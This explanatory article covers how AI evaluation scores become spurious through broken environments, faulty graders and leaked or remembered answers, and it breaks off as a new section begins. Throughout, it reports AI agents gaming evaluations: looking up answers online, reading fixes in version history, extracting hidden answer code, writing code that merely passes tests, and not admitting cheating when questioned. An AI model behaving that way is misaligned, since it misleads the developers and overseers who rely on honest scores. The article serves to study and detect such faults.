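# Recognizing Spurious AI Evaluation Results: Checklists and Expert Judgment

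## What is a spurious evaluation result?

In an AI evaluation, researchers measure what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results by a fixed rule. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores shape decisions about which models to release, fund and deploy. Using the scores this way only makes sense if a pass means that the model has the ability being tested and a fail means that it lacks it. But a model can fail because the test machine lacks a file that the task needs, or pass because a copy of the answer is in a folder that the model can open.

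An evaluation result is spurious when it does not reflect whether the model has the ability the test is meant to measure. A *spurious failure* is a recorded failure caused by something easily fixed rather than a lack of ability. A *spurious success* is a recorded pass that the model got without having the ability.

### From instruction to score

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes a simple made-up task. The agent is told to fix a program's login code, which lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty.

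A language model by itself produces only text. To let it work on the code, evaluators add a *scaffold*, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and feed the results back. The model and scaffold together form an *agent*. The agent works inside an *environment*, which is the computer system, files and services in which it attempts the task. Here, the environment contains a copy of the software and whatever it needs to run. The agent reads the login code, edits it, runs it, looks at the errors and tries again. It stops when it judges the task complete or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The *transcript* records all of this, from the instructions to the last tool output.

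Then a *grader* decides whether the attempt succeeded. In the simplest version of this task, the grader is two small programs that try to log in, one with an empty password and one with no password value. If the software rejects both, the agent passes. The agent's own report doesn't count. In Anthropic's example, an agent that says it has booked a flight succeeds only if the database contains a reservation.

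Errors can occur at each of these points, and some of them lower the score. An instruction may require a script without specifying its location, while the grader checks only one place, so that a capable agent fails the task. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found this problem. A bug in the scaffold may cut the instruction short. The environment may also lack a software package. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the research lab Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing packages.

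Faults in the environment can also raise a score. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public software, agents found later versions of the code, including the fixes, in the project's version history. Graders also make mistakes, both passing wrong solutions and failing correct ones. For example, an agent would pass the login test if it blocked only the two inputs tested and still allowed a password made of spaces.

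Flaws in an evaluation can distort a score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Then a researcher at Anthropic found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much of the gain came from each change. Some of it may come from better *elicitation*, the work of prompting, equipping or training a model so that it performs to its full ability on a test.

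Chance is a separate problem. A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time. More runs average out this variation, but not the effect of a missing package, which spoils every run in the same way. Ten failures caused by the same missing package are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

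### Spurious, real and tradeoff failures

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them.

- A *spurious* failure has a simple repair that would work on nearly all tasks and has nothing to do with underlying ability. Example: a bug in the agent's code cuts off part of the task instructions.
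- A *real* failure has no obvious repair. Example: the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy repair for the task at hand, but the repair may do harm on other tasks. Example: the agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. An evaluator could tell it to hurry, and it might then make careless mistakes where care pays.

How evaluators treat a failure depends on whether they label it spurious, real, or a tradeoff. They first work on a set of practice tasks and then run a separate test set. On the test set, they correct every spurious failure by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the run and letting it continue, or counting it as a success. They leave real failures uncorrected. They can correct tradeoffs like spurious failures, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks and leave any that remain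 uncorrected. METR wanted to estimate what a user with clever prompts, or a thief with a stolen copy, could get out of a model with moderate effort, without having to do all of that work first.

The classification is tentative. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked by experiment whether the three groups are natural clusters. The definition is also awkward to apply because it depends on whether a repair is easy, which one often learns only by trying it. The terms are useful only as a working vocabulary.

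Running out of tokens is hard to classify, and METR's lists place it under all three headings. If somebody set the wrong limit, the early stop is a bug and therefore spurious. If the agent used up its tokens by being too careful, it is a tradeoff. If the model misjudges how many tokens an approach will take, guessing too high on one task and too low on the next, it is a real failure. The transcript can end the same way in all three cases, with the agent cut off mid-task.

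Even when a limit is set as intended, whether it is a fault depends on what the test is for. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity benchmark with a tight token budget that halts the agent early. If the benchmark is supposed to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, the budget makes the score misleading. If it explicitly measures one model with one scaffold on one budget, the limit is part of what it measures, and the only open question is how far the result applies to other settings. The distinction matters in practice because, in one analysis they cite, performance on cyberattack tasks kept rising with token use up to 50 million tokens.

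An evaluator can at least report the token limit and say whether it affected the results. In its tests of Chinese open models, METR gave two versions of DeepSeek-R1 8 million tokens per run and the other models 2 million. It judged that a bigger budget would have substantially helped only one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, but its access to that model was too unreliable for longer runs.

Whether a recorded failure is spurious can depend on what the test is meant to measure. On a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result, but the grader recorded a failure. Anthropic regards the solution as better than the expected one, which seems right if the test is meant to measure how well an agent serves customers. An airline testing whether agents keep to the spirit of its policy might well still count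 it as a failure.

### Task validity and outcome validity

A more formal account comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They treat an evaluation as a chain with two links, from ability to success at the task and from success at the task to the recorded score. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. *Outcome validity* means that the grader's verdict correctly indicates whether the agent solved the task. Each link can break in two directions, which gives four basic faults:

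| | Score too high | Score too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No task validity | An agent without the ability can solve the task by a shortcut | Even an agent with the ability cannot solve the task |
| No outcome validity | The grader passes a wrong solution | The grader fails a right solution |

The most striking shortcut that Zhu and colleagues found is in the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent should decline. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the ticket unchanged, so it passes. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper classifies this as a problem of task validity, but it could equally be a fault in the grader, which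 would have caught the empty responses if it had required a reply. The two conditions are therefore harder to separate in practice than in theory.

Stating the definitions doesn't guarantee validity either. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualise scientific data, adopts both. Its case for task validity is that the designers drew up a taxonomy of the abilities such agents need and labelled each task with the abilities it targets. The labels show what each task is meant to test, but they don't rule out a shortcut that lets an agent pass without those abilities.

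There is a further complication when a model breaks the rules. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Here is what the same data give under three ways of treating such attempts:

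| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

Marking a pass by cheating as a failure, as the first row does, may replace a spurious success with a spurious failure, because the cheating doesn't show that the model would have failed without it. Discarding these attempts avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

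### Which error is worse

When an evaluation tests for a dangerous ability, a spurious failure is usually more worrying than a spurious success, because a developer may release the model with fewer precautions than it needs. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that they had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity evaluation because the models sometimes refused the task or stopped engaging with it, and the score counted both as failures. Kirgis and colleagues write that without the transcripts, the researchers might have concluded that the models were not technically capable of cyberattacks.

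A buyer, by contrast, risks choosing a worse product because it scored higher. An airline that relied only on the τ-bench airline score would have preferred the agent that never answers to the one built on GPT-4o.

Correcting results carries the same two risks. METR warns that its method may underestimate a model if evaluators mistake spurious failures for real ones, and may overestimate it if they mistake real failures for spurious ones. Evaluators therefore also need to recognize sound results, because seeing faults everywhere is not much better than seeing none.

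### Three things called a checklist

People disagree about whether the skill of recognizing spurious results can be written down, often because they mean different things by "checklist", a word with at least three meanings.

A checklist can be a procedure whose steps the user reads and carries out one by one. In METR's guidelines, which are largely of this type, the user finds the most important causes of failure on the practice tasks, addresses them, repeats the process, and then runs the test set.

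"Checklist" can also mean a list for confirmation, where the user does the work from memory and then pauses to confirm that nothing important is missing. The guidelines include something similar for outside reviewers, who confirm, among other points, that every failed run has a written summary of why the model failed.

"Checklist" can also mean a set of criteria for judging finished work, like the one Zhu and colleagues drew up for benchmarks. An assessor checks a complete benchmark against each criterion, such as whether its designers have isolated the agent from the correct answers, and gives one point for each criterion it meets.

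These types of list make very different demands on the user. A list for confirmation keeps people who already know how to do the work from forgetting part of it. A list of criteria is useful only if the user can tell whether a benchmark meets them. For example, one item in the list by Zhu and colleagues requires the correct answer to be complex enough to prevent guessing, and someone still has to decide how complex is enough. The success of one type of list is therefore weak evidence about the others.

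The question is whether a competent non-expert can use a written list to find what an expert finds, including faults not yet on any list.

A competent non-expert is someone who can follow complicated instructions and read a transcript carefully, but who has not spent months reading transcripts.

Some spurious failures come from the model's habits, such as waiting for a human's approval that will never arrive. In 2024, METR tentatively proposed that an attentive person without special knowledge of the task should be able to detect these failures, and that GPT-4 could learn to do so with high accuracy. Being detectable in this way was a condition for calling such a failure spurious, and METR had not tested whether it held.

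"What an expert finds" can also vary between experts. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench by hand and found faults in 25. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24, but only 20 tasks were on both lists.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even the most rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will discover. If they are right, no list of known faults will ever be complete. But a list can also include signs that something is wrong, whatever the cause. In its list, for example, METR tells evaluators to be suspicious of wildly different scores on repeated runs of the same task.

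## How do broken environments and faulty graders distort a score?

When a software package is missing, the transcript usually shows the error "No module named", followed by the package's name. On most benchmarks this error points to a fault in the environment, but the hardest version of CORE-Bench is an exception. According to its official page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent gets only the code of a published paper and must install every library, run the code and answer questions about the results. An evaluator who installed the packages in advance to fix the error would remove part of the test.

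An evaluator therefore can't tell from the error message alone whether a failure is spurious. They also have to know which ability the test targets and whether the agent could have got past the error. If a CORE-Bench agent's machine had no internet connection, the same message would appear, but the failure would be spurious because no agent, however skilled, can download a library without a network.

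### Environment faults

**Missing or mismatched tools.** Kirgis and colleagues report that in many evaluations, tool errors account for more than half of all failed tasks. Some of these errors may not be faults in the environment, since an agent can also cause one by typing a bad command. Many real faults do no harm because the agent finds another way to do the task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its severity scale of 0 to 3. A clear tool failure gets a 2 if it doesn't appear to affect the validity of the evaluation and a 3 if it affects whether the task passes. To tell a 2 from a 3, a reviewer has to read what the agent did after the error.

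A mismatched library version is harder to spot than a missing package, because the error looks like an ordinary programming mistake when the agent writes code for a newer release than the one installed. Zhu and colleagues recommend stating the versions in the prompt. If the agent then ignores them, the error is a real mistake.

**Dead links** appear in the transcript as a "not found" page or a failed download, often followed by a search for another copy. One CORE-Bench task became impossible because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. In a test of web research, however, a dead link may be a normal obstacle if the information exists elsewhere. Benchmarks that use live websites go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues note that more than half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a web-search benchmark, changed in some way within a year.

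A website can also change in a way that breaks only the grader. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had a task whose grader looked for a page element labelled "search-date". The site's owners removed the label, and the grader then failed agents that had done everything right. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a companion post to the work of Zhu and colleagues, reports that OSWorld understated agents' performance by 28 percentage points as a result. In such a case, the agent's transcript contains no error.

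A bug in the scaffold can **truncate the instructions**. A cut in the middle of a sentence is easy to see at the top of the transcript, but if the cut falls at the end of a sentence, the instructions look complete and the agent seems to have ignored a requirement it never received. The only sure check is to compare the transcript with the original task file. Incomplete instructions can still be a fair challenge when the agent has someone to ask. For example, a customer-service agent should ask which of two reservations the customer wants to cancel, but an agent working alone on a bug report has nobody to ask.

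A **timeout** ends the transcript in the middle of the work, with no final answer. A slow machine can cause this as easily as a slow agent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when most failures are timeouts, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in score, which a reader may mistake for a gain in ability. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes. But a time limit may be essential when a test measures whether an agent can write fast programs.

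Websites and online services often set rate limits, which cap the number of requests they accept in a given period. Beyond the cap, they return an error such as "too many requests", and the agent may retry until it runs out of steps. Rate limits kept agents from completing tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website use. Evaluators often trigger the limits themselves, for instance by running many agents at once, so the failures may cluster by time of day rather than by task difficulty. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a benchmark detect such interruptions and stop the evaluation. A rate limit would be a legitimate part of the task if the instructions stated a quota and asked the agent to plan within it.

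These problems occur in ordinary evaluations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which should take around a day. In practice, the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing, and METR has to restart runs.

### Matching an answer

Loosening a grader's rule to accept more right answers tends to let in some wrong ones too. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a car, the reference answer is "blue", and the agent answers "light blue". A grader that requires an exact match fails this answer. A grader that looks for the word "blue" anywhere in the answer passes it, but also passes "not blue" and "red, green or blue". Zhu and colleagues say that a substring grader must handle both negation and answers that name every possibility.

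The default scorer of DSGym, a collection of data-science tasks, treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers. Whether the resulting failure is spurious depends on the instructions. If they required two decimal places, Zhu and colleagues would count "0.2" as a true failure, because the agent didn't follow the format. If they didn't specify the number of decimal places, the failure would be spurious, because the agent could only guess.

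An experiment in *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader matters. Zheng and Hsu ran LAMBDA, an agent system for data analysis, on 153 DSGym tasks that each have a single number as the answer. A human reader judged 72 of the answers correct. Zheng and Hsu then graded the same outputs with three automatic methods. The crudest accepted the last number in the output if it was within 2% of the reference. The second kept the 2% rule but first searched for the passage most likely to contain the answer, using words from the question and phrases such as "the answer is". The third gave each answer that the strict grader had rejected to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which found the intended answer in the full output and accepted it if it was within 3% of the reference.

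| Grader | Correct answers accepted (of 72) | Wrong answers accepted (of 81) | Score the agent would get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, last number in the output | 19 (26%) | 0 | 12% |
| Strict, better search for the answer | 62 (86%) | 0 | 41% |
| Lenient, with a language model | 70 (97%) | 0 | 46% |
| Human reader | 72 | – | 47% |

The agent's work is the same in every row. LAMBDA tends to end with suggestions for next steps, and on one task it computed the right value, 4.4, and then added a numbered list. A grader that takes the last number is unlikely to extract the right answer from output like that.

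The lenient grader's figures probably overstate its accuracy slightly. One person assigned all the human labels, could see the automatic grades during the first pass, and applied the same 3% tolerance as the language model. None of the 70 accepted answers was found to be wrong, but the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as about 4%. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* when no errors turn up in *n* cases. The answers were also single numbers, which are much easier for a language model to grade correctly than an essay or a travel plan.

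All three rows also depend on a prompt that Zheng and Hsu call a nudge. When the system found no clear number, it asked the agent to reply with only the number. Nudges raised the number of gradable runs from 55 to 149 out of 153. Without them, even the lenient grader found only 25 of the 72 correct answers. Zheng and Hsu interpret the nudge as a cue about format, which has some support because repeating the original question in the nudge brought no further benefit. But in 78 of the 94 runs that became gradable with nudges, the lenient grader had found no answer in the earlier output. In some of those runs, the agent may have needed the extra turn to finish its analysis, so the nudge may have helped with more than format.

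Language models can also fail at comparing an answer with the correct one. On a WebArena task about the length of a route, the correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", which comes to 53, and the language-model grader accepted it. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* estimates that this grader and WebArena's strict text matching together misstate agents' scores by 1.6 to 5.2 points. The good result from LAMBDA therefore doesn't show that other language-model graders are reliable, and evaluators have to check each one against human judgments on the kind of answer it will grade.

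### The rescoring of Claude Opus 4.5

Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. Corrections to the grading and the task set then raised the score to 95%.

The main grading error came from an attempt to be careful. The designers had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run 95% of the time. For three runs, the usual formula gives

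mean ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3), or about mean ± 5*s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. This works when the results vary. When the code gives exactly the same result each time, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Any rounding then counts as an error, which would explain the rejected answer of "96.12".

This fault and the ambiguous questions affected eight tasks. Kapoor's team read the model's answers to all eight and marked them correct, and they dropped the task with the dead dataset link. The leaderboard's percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the corrections and 42 of 44 after, a net gain of seven, so one of the eight had presumably passed already. The two remaining failures look real. The model either couldn't resolve conflicts between packages, which is a fair reason to fail on this benchmark, or picked out the wrong results.

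The team has good grounds for the new score, but it isn't comparable with the others on the leaderboard because no other agent's score was manually corrected. In addition, checking rejected answers can only raise a score.

The 36 points from the scaffold are harder to classify. The earlier Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the old scaffold and 42% with Claude Code, so the old scaffold wasn't clearly broken. Kapoor doesn't know why the models differ. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or the old scaffold's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. A repair that helps one model and harms another resembles what METR calls a tradeoff, but across models instead of tasks.

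Kapoor also observes that many of the grading errors had been invisible until then. When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%. They genuinely failed most tasks, so it made little difference that the grader would also have rejected a good answer. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by a correct method slightly different from the one the designers expected, and the grader marked it wrong. A grader that works well at launch can therefore become the main source of failures later, even if nobody changes it.

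### Checking what the agent left behind

Some graders inspect the system the agent worked on rather than its answer. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the grader compares the final reservation database with the one that correct actions would have produced, and on some tasks it also looks for required phrases in the agent's replies. When a request is impossible, the correct database is the original one, so the agent that returned only empty responses could pass 19 of the 50 tasks (38%).

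The 35% scored by the agent built on GPT-4o is hard to interpret against such a baseline, because an agent can lose points by acting. It may pass difficult booking tasks but grant requests it should have refused, failing tasks it would have passed by doing nothing. The total score doesn't separate these effects. Grading errors on τ-bench can also lower scores as well as raise them. The hand audit of the 50 tasks found data-type errors that made the grader fail correct cancellations.

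### Software tests

On coding benchmarks, the grader is usually a set of software tests. An agent on SWE-bench is given a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, but it doesn't see the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they catch damage to the rest of the program. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

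The tests come from the original fix, whose author wrote them to check that particular change. Two years ago OpenAI tried to weed out the tasks where such tests caused trouble. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and the result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

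- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution doesn't need. One task asks for a diagram tool to show the type hints in Python code. The original fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, though the task never mentions it. A correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error before the tests even begin.
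- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task didn't describe. One original fix repaired three separate problems in a mathematical function. The task describes one of them and the tests cover all three, so the agent in effect gets a truncated instruction.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The percentages work out to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Faulty tasks may therefore have made up most of the remaining room for improvement.

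An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too easy to pass, because that requires examining successes. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of successes that found agents had passed without a correct fix on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the original benchmark. Stronger tests changed the ranking of 24% of the agents on the Verified leaderboard. Since one audit examined failures and the other examined successes, neither gives the full error rate.

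KernelBench, where agents write fast low-level programs for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 points because its grader tried too few kinds of input. For example, an agent might be asked to write a program for ReLU, a function that returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass, even if the grader runs thousands of them.

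OpenAI had advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice after an audit reported in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, more than the roughly 70% that are sound, so they must be passing some of the broken ones. This is possible partly because "broken" includes tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review found it in only 4.1%.

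### An error too small to see in the score

The error that a do-nothing agent exposes is obvious once someone runs one, but most grader errors are smaller. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, led METR to understate the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. For comparison, METR's published time horizon for that model on its older task set was 122 minutes, with a confidence interval from 59 to 252 minutes. A 16% error would fall well within a range that wide. Nobody could have inferred the bug from the score, and more runs would have repeated the error.

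METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 of the 170 tasks in the original set and updated 53, generally because a task's description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or its scoring had errors.

### Testing the test with a known answer and an empty one

Two simple checks need no judgment to run. In a known-solution test, the evaluator puts a correct solution through the environment and the grader, and it should pass. In an empty-solution test, the evaluator submits nothing, and it should fail. Zhu and colleagues recommend the first in the form of an automatic "oracle solver" that comes with the benchmark. Here is how the two checks would probably have fared against the faults above:

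| Fault | Known solution | Empty solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench passes an agent that does nothing | Misses it | Catches it |
| KernelBench-style inputs that are all negative | Misses it | Catches it, if "empty" means a program that returns zeros |
| Missing package | Catches it, if the solution needs the package and runs on the agent's own machine | Misses it |
| Dead dataset link; changed website on OSWorld | Catches both, if someone reruns it after the change | Misses both |
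| Rate limits | Misses them, unless it runs under full load | Misses them |
| Truncated instructions | Misses them, because the solution doesn't depend on the instructions | Misses them |
| CORE-Bench interval of zero width | Misses it on the same machine | Misses it |
| Tests that reject correct code | Misses them | Misses them |
| Tests that accept plausible but wrong code | Misses them | Misses them |
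| Language-model grader that accepts "45 + 8" for 63 | Misses it | Misses it |

SWE-bench Verified is the best evidence for the lower half of the table because both checks are built into the benchmark. Every problem has tests that fail on the unchanged code (the empty solution) and pass on the original fix (the known solution). All 82 flawed problems had passed both checks.

The checks are still worth running because they take little effort, and the one that submits an empty answer would have quickly exposed one of the most embarrassing results in this literature. But they test the grader only on the two easiest cases. To catch the other faults, an evaluator needs a correct solution that differs from the reference, such as a fix that gives the function a name other than `get_annotation`, and a wrong one that resembles it, such as an answer of 53 minutes when the right answer is 63. A program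 can run these tests too, but someone has to think of them first. CORE-Bench's designers checked every paper by hand and still didn't anticipate the alternative methods that Opus 4.5 would use. Someone found these missing test cases by reading answers from the model that the grader had rejected.

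## How can an evaluator tell ability from a leaked or remembered answer?

Even with a working environment and a sound grader, an agent can pass a task because it had the answer. It may have learned the answer in training, since many benchmarks and their solutions are on the public web and developers train models on much of the web. Or it may have found the answer during the test, on a website, in a leftover file or in a project's version history. Both are forms of contamination. An agent can also pass without having the answer or doing the task, by producing whatever outcome the grader checks for.

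An evaluator needs to know whether the model looked up the answer or remembered it, because the remedies differ. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up a solution but not from remembering one. Writing new questions after the model's training ended rules out memory, but an agent with web access may still find the answers if someone has posted them.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. Under this definition, an agent can cheat while following every instruction it received.

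### What CAISI found in its own transcripts

In late 2025 CAISI used language models to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. People then checked each successful case.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Successful cases | Share of transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
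| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Wrote code that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version), 15 tasks | Caused the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | At least five models; no count published | 4.8% |

The percentages are lower bounds, because the search can miss cases. In a separate test by Mohl and colleagues, a scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught about 70% of leaked answers. The percentages also pool all the models, which hides how uneven the cheating was. All five cases of code written to fit the tests came from o4-mini, so the rate was 1% for that model, compared with 0.2% across all models. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests that the tasks were mainly at fault.

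Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench analysis tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also counts attempts, so its rates can't be compared directly with CAISI's rate of successful cheating. All five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and The Decoder lists rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheating.

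CAISI also faulted its own instructions, which had never told agents not to look up Cybench answers online. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it now runs coding tests offline and limits agents in cybersecurity tests to installing packages and visiting approved sites. Banning all internet access in the cybersecurity tests would also have blocked legitimate uses, such as reading a programming language's documentation.

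### Text that matches a known solution

If a model's answer matches a long passage of a published solution word for word, that is good evidence that the model has seen the solution. The evidence is weaker if the model could have produced the same text some other way.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and a note that it had perhaps appeared in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. Skill alone doesn't explain this, but the model could have learned about the parameter from the software's public release notes, as a human programmer might, without seeing the benchmark.

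OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, using up to 15 turns to draw out details. The published examples vary in strength. In one, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. It could have inferred almost none of this from the prompt, so memory is by far the best explanation.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word, which OpenAI presents as recall of the fix. But the fix deleted those lines, so they come from the older version of the library, which any agent attempting the task can read. The prompt had already included the purpose of the fix. The quotation shows that the model had learned the library's code well, which is weaker evidence that it had learned the solution.

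Overlap alone also can't show where the text came from. An agent may have read it in the environment earlier in the run, so the evaluator has to check the earlier tool outputs before attributing the overlap to training data.

### Too little work

In METR's guidelines, each task comes with a guide to the behaviour and skills it should require. If the guide says that a task normally takes repeated debugging, a working solution written without any debugging counts as evidence of memorization. A high score from an agent that shows poor understanding of the problem also counts as evidence of memorization.

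The model may have written a clean first draft simply because it is good at the task. METR wrote the guidelines in 2024, and a model released two years later may easily write a program that took the models of that time many attempts. The model may also have done work that does not appear in the transcript. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote out any reasoning for the actions classified as cheating, because the model controls how much reasoning it produces at each step.

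A high score despite poor understanding is harder to attribute to ability, but it could come from luck rather than a leaked or remembered answer. Some CORE-Bench questions have so few plausible answers that agents guessed correctly. Mohl and colleagues found that some models reported a p-value as "<0.05", as many scientific papers do, without completing the analysis.

A suspiciously short successful run has the same possible causes, but the agent may also have found the answer without doing the task. One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines on the final plot. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting script, read the labels in the code, and answered without running any of the scripts. The human grade was 3, the most severe on the scale. The same run would have been reasonable in a test of reading code.

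Run length is most useful for deciding which transcripts to read first. It's a poor way to filter out copied answers, because an agent can work for a long time and then copy one.

Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace reading its transcripts. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

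### A lower score on new questions

If a model does well on a benchmark's published questions and worse on new ones of equal difficulty, exposure to the published questions probably inflated the first score. Of these signs, only this one measures how much the exposure mattered. However, equal difficulty is not guaranteed, since new questions may be harder and altered versions of the published ones may be more confusing.

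Removing the source of the answers has a similar weakness. CAISI's *Background* to its review reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Hugging Face also hosts software and data that an agent might use legitimately, so some of the drop could come from losing access to these.

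Even if a model's score doesn't drop on new questions written in the same style as the original benchmark questions, the score might still overstate the model's general ability. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model on duplicates of some benchmark items also improves its performance on other items from the same benchmark.

### Before excluding a task

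METR recommends that evaluators collect specific evidence of memorization before excluding a high-scoring task. A much higher score on one task than on the others isn't sufficient evidence, because the task may be easier than its designers thought or the model may be unusually good at it.

A developer that wants its model to look less dangerous has an incentive to explain away the model's successes, so METR advises caution in discounting them. If the evidence shows that memory significantly raised the score on a task, the evaluator drops the task and recalculates the weights of the rest. For other spurious successes, METR advises altering and rerunning the task only if a clear bug makes it differ from its specification, or if new human trials show that it has become significantly easier.

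Evaluators benefit from knowing in advance which answers a model could have remembered. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes the privacy labels on METR's HCAST tasks, which show whether only METR has seen the task, the problem is public, or a solution is public. If a task is fully private, an evaluator who suspects a remembered answer should probably look for a different fault.

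### A copied fix and a remembered key

Two transcripts from Mohl and colleagues show how far specific evidence can take a reviewer.

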